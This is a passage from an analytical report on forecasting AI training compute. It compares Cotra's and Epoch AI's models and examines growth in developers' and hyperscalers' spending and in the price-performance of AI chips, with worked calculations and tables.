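| 2020 to 2025 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 months |
| 2025 to 2040 | 2.3 years | 2.5 years | 14 months |
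| After spending reaches its cap | 23 years | 2.5 years | 27 months |
| After hardware also levels off | 23 years | No further growth | 23 years |

A single doubling time can't describe such a path. Extending the first period's rate of compute growth to 2040 would give 36 doublings after 2025, while Cotra's assumptions imply fewer than 13.

In her post *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her estimates were still changing and that she had not settled many of the inputs. She considered her hardware forecast "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates. Hadshar quotes her as saying that she had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's technical forecasts, and that she trusted her own forecast mainly up to about 2040.

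### A hybrid forecast from 2022

In 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla of Epoch AI extended the combined trend, as a direct extrapolation would, but used an argument about spending to decide when it would slow down.

They had found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Before then it had doubled roughly every 20 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They assumed that growth would eventually slow to the earlier rate. To estimate when, they repeated Carey's calculation with the six-month doubling time and three sets of assumptions about hardware.

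The formula for *T* closely reproduces their dates. With Carey's starting cost of $10 million and a constant ceiling of $200 billion, it gives 8.3, 9.4 and 12.2 years for the three rates of price decline. Adding Epoch AI's allowance for specialised hardware gives 8.3, 12.4 and 18.2 years:

| Scenario | Compute per dollar rises tenfold in | Extra time from specialised hardware | Fast growth lasts about | Weight |
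|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | Very little | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 years | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 years | 18 years | 0.05 |

The researchers placed a range of possible dates around each of the three dates and combined the ranges using these weights, which are their best guesses.

The growth rate doesn't drop suddenly at the reversion date. Let *F* be the fast growth rate, *M* the slower one associated with Moore's law and *R* the year of reversion. The growth rate *g* in year *t* is a weighted geometric mean:

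**g = Fʷ × M¹⁻ʷ**

**w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (R − 2022)²))**

In 2022 the weight *w* is 1, so compute grows at the fast rate. The weight then falls towards zero, and growth approaches the slower rate. Epoch AI describes the weight as one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. Under that formula, the weight takes about 18% longer to reach one half, which is 9.4 years after 2022 if the reversion date is 8 years after 2022.

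With a reversion date of 2030, the doubling time lengthens from 6 months in 2022 to 6.9 months in 2026, 9.6 months in 2030 and 17 months in 2038. Growth thus remains well above Moore's law for years after 2030, even though the argument for that date is that spending should have reached its ceiling by then.

The researchers simulated 10,000 paths. Each had its own reversion date and used growth rates estimated from a random resample of past models. The median path reaches 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest training run in 2030 and 1.8 × 10³⁵ FLOP in 2050. Epoch AI described these as projections of past trends rather than predictions.

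The hybrid doesn't forecast spending, so readers have to work out what its path would cost. Hadshar gives Cotra's 2022 estimate that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025. If that amount doubles every 2.5 years, the median training run in 2050 would cost about $47 trillion. That would be roughly three-quarters of US output that year, assuming the economy grows 3% a year from about $30 trillion.

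The high cost comes partly from an inconsistency. In the bearish scenario, which has three-quarters of the weight, compute per dollar doubles only every 3.6 years, yet compute itself doubles every 20 months after the reversion. Spending would therefore have to keep rising by about 25% a year after reaching its ceiling. The researchers recognised part of this problem, writing that the doubling time could become much longer than 20 months if Moore's law broke down and budgets grew only with the economy.

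### Spending and prices affect each other

Multiplying separate forecasts of spending and price-performance is misleading if spending changes price-performance. Heavy demand can raise chip prices, as it raised rental prices in early 2026, so part of any increase in spending goes to sellers' profits. Chip makers also use their income to develop better chips. Spending can therefore hold price-performance back at first and improve it a few years later.

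Both effects would work in reverse. If spending stopped growing, chip makers might have to accept lower profits, and each dollar would buy more compute. If profit makes up 60% of a system's price, selling at cost would multiply compute per dollar by 2.5, equal to a little over two years of improvement at the recent 49% a year. But chip makers could do this only once, and lower profits would leave them less money for research.

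Cotra's list of hardware gains includes a similar effect. If chips improved more slowly, manufacturers could spread their research costs over more sales and buyers could keep each chip longer. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes this as hardware first getting better, then cheaper.

A simple equation shows how much these effects matter. Let *a* be the growth rate of spending, *h* the rate at which price-performance would grow without any increase in spending, and *k* the effect of spending growth on price-performance:

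**growth of compute = a + (h + k × a) = h + (1 + k) × a**

Suppose spending growth falls from 70% a year to 3%, a drop of 0.50 in its logarithmic rate. If the two trends are independent, *k* is zero and compute growth also falls by 0.50. If more spending improves chips and *k* is 0.2, compute growth falls by 0.60. If the effect on prices dominates and *k* is −0.2, it falls by 0.40.

Compute would keep growing at its old rate only if *k* were −1, so that price-performance sped up by exactly as much as spending slowed. If the two trends interact, that is a reason to forecast them together, for example by pairing low spending with slower chip development, but it gives little support to extrapolating compute directly.

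### Spending data are poor

Researchers can often calculate a model's training compute from its published design, but developers rarely disclose what they paid, so cost estimates can vary widely. Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's final run at about $3 million at Google's likely internal cost and $35 million at the public rental price. By comparison, OpenAI aimed to estimate compute within a factor of two or three.

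Spending can also be measured in several ways. Cotra forecast the cost of the final training run, which may be a half or a tenth of the whole project's cost. Total capex is broader than either. *Transformative AI and Compute* found it unclear how much of the past growth in compute came from spending rather than better hardware.

However, uncertainty about the level of spending has a limited effect on the estimated ceiling date when spending grows quickly. Raising the cost in Carey's calculation from $3 million to $35 million moves the date by only 1.1 to 1.4 years. The same difference would move it by almost nine years on Cotra's path after 2025, when spending grows more slowly.

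Spending data have also improved. Epoch AI can now trace Anthropic's spending on compute from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A forecaster who ignores such figures because they are imprecise, and instead extends a past doubling time of compute, still assumes that spending will keep growing as fast as the trend requires.

### Two forecasts can mean two errors

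Splitting compute into spending and price-performance adds a second source of error. Suppose spending grows at an estimated rate of 0.53 ± 0.10 and price-performance at 0.40 ± 0.05. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the combined growth rate is 0.93 ± 0.11. Measuring compute directly might give a more precise estimate of its past growth.

That precision applies only to the past. Future compute still depends on spending and prices, even if a forecaster doesn't estimate them. If spending slows, a forecast that extends earlier growth could be far too high, however accurately that growth was measured.

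The separate inputs can still be badly wrong. In 2022, Cotra revised the starting level of her hardware forecast for three reasons that Hadshar quotes. The A100 delivered two to three times as much compute per dollar as the older chip she had used. Large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed. Utilisation had also risen from about one third to one half. Together, these corrections raise her starting estimate of compute per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13.5, equal to six and a half to nine years of progress in her model.

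More detail can also make a forecast look more reliable than it is. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent little time on prices and spending compared with estimating how much compute transformative AI would need. The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that one badly estimated input can ruin an otherwise good forecast. In Cotra's case, that input was algorithmic progress, while her rates for spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate. The essay also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised her for using single values for important inputs instead of ranges that change over time.

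Separate inputs do make it easier to find such errors. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, about spending and hardware prices. Hadshar compared their median answers with Cotra's inputs:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
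| Doubling time of spending afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Doubling time of compute per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |

These rates imply that compute doubles every 1.25 years by Cotra's inputs and every 2.8 years by the superforecasters'. Because the inputs were separate, Hadshar could identify spending growth as the largest source of the difference, which could not be seen from the combined figures alone. Many superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs, while Cotra worked backwards from what companies and governments could afford.

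One team of superforecasters found that five of its eight members had relied on outdated hardware prices, so some of their forecasts for 2024 were worse than what chips had already achieved. Anyone could discover this mistake by checking the price of a chip, but it would have been much harder to notice in a single forecast of compute.

The two-part split can also leave out the length of training runs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that Cotra had no separate term for it, although developers were making their runs longer. A forecast of training compute needs this term, as well as the share of a developer's chips assigned to the run.

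### Counting chips instead of dollars

A forecaster can avoid prices altogether by starting from the physical supply of chips. Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon, and the total area of chips they produce is a measure of output. At constant utilisation, the growth of training compute then follows from:

**training compute = chip area × performance per unit of area × share of chips used × running time**

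Splitting compute into the number of chips and their speed may be more stable because it leaves out chip makers' profits. If a chip maker doubles its price, price-performance halves and spending may double, but the number of chips and their speed stay the same. Forecasting in physical units avoids having to predict those two changes.

The physical terms also have clear limits in the short run. New chip factories take years to build, so chip production over the next two or three years depends largely on factories that already exist or are under construction. AI chip production can temporarily grow faster than total chip production by taking capacity from phones and other products, but only until it has taken all of that capacity.

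Over longer periods, the physical split also depends on spending, because the number of factories companies build depends on how much they expect customers to spend. The formula has no term for what the economy can afford, so projecting chip area 20 years ahead from its recent growth would repeat the mistake of a direct extrapolation.

The two splits describe the same chips, so they should agree. If chip area grows by 30% a year and performance per unit of area by 20%, capacity grows by a factor of 1.56. Spending growth of 10% and price-performance growth of 40% give a consistent factor of 1.54. If a forecaster kept the same physical forecast but expected spending to grow by 50%, the factor calculated from spending and price-performance would be 2.1. The forecaster would then have to explain where the extra chips would come from or expect chip prices to rise.

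## How fast has spending on AI compute grown?

Spending on AI compute has grown by a factor of 1.7 to 4 a year, depending on who is spending. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure has risen by about 70% a year. The cost of the largest machines has nearly doubled each year, and the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year. Spending has grown fastest at OpenAI, where it has tripled each year, and Anthropic, where it has quadrupled. A forecast of one buyer's compute therefore needs to use that buyer's growth rate.

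### The cost of a training run

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated it for 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it appeared. The cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every 9.5 months.

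A developer can use the same chips for several models, so the researchers charged each run only for the value that the hardware lost while the run lasted. They started from the price of a chip and multiplied it by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. A full cluster therefore costs about twice as much as its chips. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve, which leaves 72% of the price after one year. In simplified form:

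**cost of a run ≈ value of the cluster at the start × 0.32 × running time in years + energy**

By this formula, a three-month training run costs about 8% of the cluster's price on new hardware and about 4% on two-year-old hardware, excluding energy. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, and the training run cost $40 million, or 5% of that.

As a check, the researchers also multiplied each run's chip-hours by the public rental price. This gave costs about twice as high on average, since large developers own their chips or negotiate lower rents. Costs grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

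The estimate is weakest for Google's TPUs, which had no market price because Google had never sold them at the time. For the TPU v4, the researchers put the manufacturing cost at about $2,200 and the price of an equivalent chip on the open market at about $12,100. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. Without the models that required TPU cost estimates, growth rises to a factor of about 3 a year.

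On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole project, including experiments and staff. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64% of that total, research staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. Staff costs are uncertain because the researchers had to guess how much time each listed contributor spent on the model. They also left out buildings and the purchase of training data.

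If the trend continued from GPT-4, a training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to that on a single run in 2024, well ahead of the trend.

Grok 4, a later model, provides a rough test of the older trend. Its 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $410 million with 8-bit numbers or $820 million with 16-bit ones, assuming one-third utilisation and $1.95 per H100-hour, the rate Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2024. If GPT-4 cost $80 million at rental prices, twice its estimated cost to the developer, growth by a factor of 2.5 a year implies about $680 million by July 2025. That falls between the two estimates for Grok 4, so Grok 4 is consistent with the trend, although xAI's actual costs may have been quite different.

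More recent company figures usually cover all training rather than one run. Epoch AI uses press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, plus $2.7 billion on inference. The $4.1 billion includes experiments and failed attempts, so it is only an upper limit on the cost of any single run that year.

### The cost of the largest machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* measures whole machines instead of the runs that use them. Its growth rates come from 57 systems that were among the ten fastest in the world when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025:

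| Property of the leading machines | Annual growth factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 2.5 | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Hardware cost, in 2025 dollars | 1.9 | 1.8 to 2.1 |

The hardware cost covers chips, servers and networks, but not buildings or power plants. This cost grew faster than the number of chips, so each year buyers paid about 19% more per chip, including its share of servers and networks, and got 60% more speed per chip.

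Where owners had not published a cost, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by known prices. They expect 90% of their figures to be within a factor of three of the true cost. Such errors matter less for a growth rate if they affect early and late systems in the same way. The dataset's limited coverage is a larger problem, because it contains only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

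Growth estimates also depend on which systems are compared. Summit, a US government machine that led the field in January 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus, xAI's machine, led in March 2025 and cost about $7 billion, 35 times as much. Comparing these two implies that cost grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, close to the estimate for the top ten. But Summit was far ahead of most machines of its time, so Colossus was only a little over 50 times as fast, which implies that speed grew by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 2.5.

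The cost of machines also grew more slowly than the cost of training runs, by a factor of 1.9 a year compared with 2.4. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives two reasons: training runs grew 1.4 times longer each year, and developers spent more on staff. Longer runs are a good explanation, since 1.9 × 1.4 is about 2.7, which is more than enough to cover the gap. Staff costs can't explain it, because Cottier and colleagues left them out of their 2.4 figure.

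Another difference remains after accounting for run length. According to Cottier and colleagues, the purchase price of the hardware used in the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Their data start three years earlier, when most training runs were small, and cover only the chips that each run used. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed, so developers could increase the hardware used in a run faster than anyone was building larger machines.

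### Anthropic and OpenAI

The newest and fastest-growing series covers total compute spending by Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known independent developers. The growth factors of 4 for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate.

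Anthropic's stock market listing documents support the estimate. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the expense for the first nine months was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier. That implies about $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter.

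Annualized spending rose about 91-fold in the 3.1 years between the middle of 2023 and the middle of the third quarter of 2026, or by a factor of 4.2 a year. The nine-month comparison gives almost the same annual factor, 4.3.

Higher prices may account for part of the recent increase in spending. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, but demand exceeded what it had booked. It bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its compute has therefore probably grown less than its spending.

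Existing contracts give some indication of spending over the next year. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Its expenses over the previous 12 months were about $21 billion, if the press figures for 2025 are accurate. The committed payments alone are therefore more than three times those expenses, though some payments on leased equipment may be recorded as expenses later.

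OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much. The electrical capacity of its data centres also roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

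These trends cover only about three years and began when both companies were small. They describe the recent past well, but they are weak evidence of how fast a company spending $50 billion a year will grow.

### Capex at the hyperscalers

Spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is the best documented because they publish audited accounts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that their combined capital expenditure grew by 70% a year from early 2023 and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025.

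Companies define capex differently when they announce results. Some include finance leases (long-term leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases), and others don't. Epoch AI therefore took cash purchases and new finance leases directly from the companies' regulatory filings. Epoch AI later counted only cash purchases and again found growth of about 70% a year, from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. The market research firm Synergy Research Group follows a separate list of hyperscale operators. Its *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) reports growth of 72% in the year to June 2025.

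The trend also held in one quarter of new data. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected combined capex of $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Growth was faster in the third quarter. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion for the four largest spenders, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies had also raised their plans for 2026 since January:

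| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | 114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about 30% | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
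| Total | over $210 billion | 84% | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The figures for Microsoft's quarter are approximate because they are the total minus the other three companies' figures. The increase was uneven, with Amazon and Google more than doubling their capex.

One strong quarter doesn't necessarily mean the trend has accelerated. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If they spend $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their planned range, their capex will have grown 2.9-fold in two years, or 71% a year. Epoch AI's trend implied $770 billion for 2026 with Oracle included, so Oracle would need to spend only $30 billion to $50 billion for the five companies to match it.

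### What the companies expect for 2027

None of the four had given a figure for 2027 by the end of October. Google expected capex to "increase significantly". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said it would spend "meaningfully more", according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. Bank of America estimates hyperscaler spending at up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

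Both figures would be records but imply slower growth. A trillion dollars would be a 37% increase from $730 billion in 2026, about half the recent rate of 70%. Bank of America's estimate implies a 59% increase, or less if it covers more than four companies. For spending to keep growing at 70%, the four companies would have to spend $1.24 trillion.

Early expectations can be too low, as they were for 2026. Plans for that year rose by roughly $90 billion between January and October. The same percentage increase would raise $1 trillion to about $1.14 trillion, still below the trend.

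### What capex includes

Capex covers more than AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Google put about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion of upfront capex, and that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning it. Some money also goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity and to the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

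Amazon's total includes spending on its retail business. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and some of that $51.1 billion paid for ordinary cloud services.

Capex can also exclude some spending on AI. Meta has committed to invest 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. It will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Partners pay for the other 80%, so Meta's capex doesn't include the full cost of building capacity for its own use.

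Microsoft's changing plans for 2026 show how accounting and prices affect the total. In April the company expected to spend about $190 billion, including roughly $25 billion for higher component prices. In July it lowered the figure to $175 billion without otherwise changing its underlying plans, according to *Over $700 Billion for 2026*. Microsoft had decided to write off its buildings over 25 years instead of 15, so more of its data-centre leases counted as ordinary rentals, which are not part of capex. It later cut the figure to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

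Including other spending can bias the growth rate in either direction. Suppose a company spends $100 billion, half of it on AI hardware, and raises the total by 70% while everything else stays constant. Its spending on AI hardware rises from $50 billion to $120 billion, a factor of 2.4. If AI hardware already makes up 90% of the total, the same increase multiplies it by only 1.8. Total capex understates growth in AI spending most when AI is a small part of the business. If the cost of buildings rises faster than that of chips, total capex overstates the growth instead.

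Since 2024, the industry's spending on chips seems to have grown about as fast as its total capex, and 70% a year is a reasonable estimate for both. Epoch AI found that the amount of compute added each quarter grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while price-performance in nominal dollars improved by a factor of 1.45. Dividing the first factor by the second gives spending growth of about 72% a year. Nvidia's AI sales also settled at about 70% annual growth after their surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

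### Why developers' spending grows faster than capex

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from the hyperscalers, so their bills could grow faster than the hyperscalers' capex as they took a larger share of existing capacity. In 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million, which was negligible compared with any hyperscaler's capex. The two companies now spend at a combined rate of about $90 billion a year, based on Anthropic's third quarter and OpenAI's plan for 2026. Their spending can outpace capex in this way only until they use most of the available capacity.

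Hyperscalers record capex upfront, while developers pay rent over several years. If capex stopped growing, rents could still rise for some years as new data centres opened and the stock of chips expanded.

Spending on a training run can diverge from both, because it also depends on how a developer divides its chips between training and other uses. If a company needs more chips to serve customers, its total compute spending can quadruple while spending on its largest run grows much less. A forecast for the largest model should therefore not simply use the growth rate of Anthropic's or OpenAI's total spending.

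### How much of compute growth came from spending

The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates of spending and compute gives spending's share of compute growth:

| Buyer or project | Growth in compute | Growth in spending | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 4.2 | 2.4 | 61% |
| Largest machines | 2.5 | 1.9 | 70% |
| OpenAI | about 4 | about 3 | 79% |
| Industry (new chips and hyperscaler capex) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 58% |

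Only the row for machines uses the same systems for both rates. For training runs, Epoch AI's compute figure covers 2018 to 2024, while the costs cover 2016 to 2023. OpenAI's compute growth is for 2024 and 2025, but its spending growth includes 2026. The last row compares worldwide chip sales with the capital spending of five companies.

Combining the extreme ends of the 90% intervals puts spending's share of the growth at 44% to 83% for training runs and 59% to 85% for machines. Spending most likely accounts for more than half of the growth in every row, but the data don't show whether its share is closer to 55% or 80%.

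*Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the growth of the largest machines about equally to the number of chips and the speed of each chip. Counting chips instead of dollars understates the role of spending, because the faster chips also cost more. Buyers with a fixed budget would have had to buy fewer chips each year, so their machines would have become faster by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, even though each chip became faster by a factor of 1.6.

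## How fast has AI hardware become cheaper?

The computing performance of AI hardware per dollar has grown by about 30% to 50% a year. Epoch AI's current estimate is 49% a year since 2023, while several others are close to 30% or 40%. Over ten years, performance per dollar would increase 14-fold at 30% a year and 54-fold at 49%. The estimates differ mainly because researchers count different chips, price them differently and measure their speed with different number formats.

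### The 32-bit trend from 2006 to 2021

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI assembled a larger dataset than earlier studies had used. It covered graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images, which also suit AI because they perform many operations at once. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged two existing lists, removed duplicates and dropped GPUs from before 2006, whose speeds they could not verify. That left 470 models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. They divided each model's speed with 32-bit numbers by its price:

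| Group | GPUs | Doubling time of price-performance | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 | 33% |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 | 40% |
| Best price-performance in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 | 26% |

The faster growth for GPUs used in machine learning may not reflect faster technical progress. The difference from the growth for all GPUs was not statistically significant, and AI researchers may simply have moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu therefore settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years, as Cotra had assumed.

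Hobbhahn later wrote that the study was accurate in a narrow sense but might have misled people. It had convinced him that computing power was growing more slowly than others thought. He changed his mind because 32-bit speed is a poor measure for modern AI. It leaves out number formats with fewer bits, and it leaves out tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

The 2022 study also analyzed 16-bit performance for the 91 GPUs with suitable data. Their price-performance doubled every 2.3 years, which was not significantly different from the 32-bit result. But the 95% interval ran from 1.7 to 3.6 years, so this result does not rule out much faster growth.

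### Gains from shorter numbers

A chip can fit more arithmetic into the same area if each number has fewer bits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that AI chips were on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores as with 32-bit numbers, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. For the H100, the speedups were about 15 and 30 times.

These are large gains compared with ordinary progress. The 32-bit speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, so a 13-fold gain equals about 8.5 years of improvement. However, developers can switch from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers only once. A growth rate measured across the switch includes that gain, and extending that rate into the future assumes further gains of the same kind.

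The number format can also change which chip is the best value. In 2023, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, offered the most 32-bit performance per dollar. With 4-bit integers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times as cost-effective.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured how number formats affect a longer trend, using data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They used tensor-core speeds wherever these were available. GPUs released before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the researchers used their 32-bit speeds in the 16-bit trend. Price-performance grew 31.3% a year with 32-bit numbers and 40.8% with 16-bit ones.

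The 16-bit figure rises to 49.7% if it includes sparsity, a feature that lets newer chips skip some multiplications by zero. Sparsity doubles a chip's theoretical speed for models in which at least two of every four numbers are zero, but it doesn't help other models.

Speed per dollar improved because GPU speeds rose faster than prices. Across all 102 GPUs, 16-bit speed rose by 62.3% a year and release prices by 14.8%. Dividing 1.623 by 1.148 gives 1.41, or a 41% annual gain in speed per dollar, in line with the measured 40.8%. Among the fastest GPUs of each year, speed rose by 68.7% a year and prices by 22.7%, so speed per dollar grew slightly less, by about 37% a year.

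Other series show much slower growth in 16-bit speed because they treat tensor cores as a separate format. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that 16-bit speed per chip grows 36% a year and counts tensor cores as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the gain from tensor cores belongs in the 16-bit trend, since buyers got the extra speed.

Number formats can also affect simple comparisons between two chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, but performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. Together, these figures imply that the H100 is 102 times as fast. The comparison appears to mix formats, because the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s is 102 times about 19 teraFLOP/s, which is roughly the P100's 16-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the H100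 performs about 8.5 times as much computation per dollar, and the annual gain in computation per dollar falls from 60% to 43%.

### What the average dollar bought

All of these estimates give each chip model the same weight, regardless of how many units companies bought. A 2026 study by Epoch AI, the source of the 49% figure, instead weights each model by the number of units bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It covers 24 chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese company.

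The study multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore gets the same score as one that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations. This removes the gain that comes from merely halving the number of bits. The average for a quarter is:

**performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)**

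This is the same as averaging the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by their shares of spending. In the last quarter of 2025, with the H100 at its 2025 price as 1, the figures were:

| Chip | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
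| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Other chips | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.12 | | 139.8 |

The average rose about 2.5-fold in eleven quarters, from 0.92 in the first quarter of 2023 to 2.32 (139.8 divided by 60.12).

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the twelve quarterly averages. The fitted trend grows by 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3 years).

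### Gains came in spurts

Price-performance did not grow steadily during those three years. It rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300:

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
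| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

The average rose mainly because buyers switched chips. The GB200's performance per dollar rose only from 1.72 to 1.76, entirely because of the adjustment for inflation. The H100's rose from 0.80 to 1.00 over three years, partly because Epoch AI assumes that its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000.

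Growth had almost stopped by the end of 2025. The average rose only 2.5% in the last quarter, when Blackwell chips already accounted for most spending. A forecaster who extended the previous year's doubling would have assumed that a new generation of similar quality arrives every year, and extending the flat period before the doubling would have been just as misleading.

A reliable average needs to cover several chip generations. The study covers the end of the switch from Nvidia's A100 to the H100 and most of the switch to Blackwell, so its growth rate depends heavily on how good Blackwell was.

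### Why the fitted line is steeper than the end points

From the first quarter of 2023 to the last of 2025 is 2.75 years. If the average had grown at a constant rate between those two quarters, the annual growth factor would have been:

**(2.32 / 0.92)^(1/2.75) = 1.40**

That is growth of 40% a year instead of 49%. The two rates differ because the fitted line doesn't pass through the first and last values. The line rises threefold, from about 0.71 to about 2.14, while the actual average was 29% above it at the start and 9% above it at the end. The line is steeper than the path between the end points because the average stayed flat for a period and then rose steeply.

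The first quarter was also unusual because about 31% of spending went to a mixed group of chips, including Google's TPUs, with a high average score of 1.28. By the end of 2023, this group's share had fallen to 13% as companies rushed to buy H100s. If the calculation starts one quarter later, when the overall average was 0.87, growth between the end points is 48% a year.

The fitted line is less sensitive to one odd quarter because it uses all twelve values. But it still has a single growth rate, so it poorly describes a flat period followed by a jump.

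### The effect of 4-bit arithmetic

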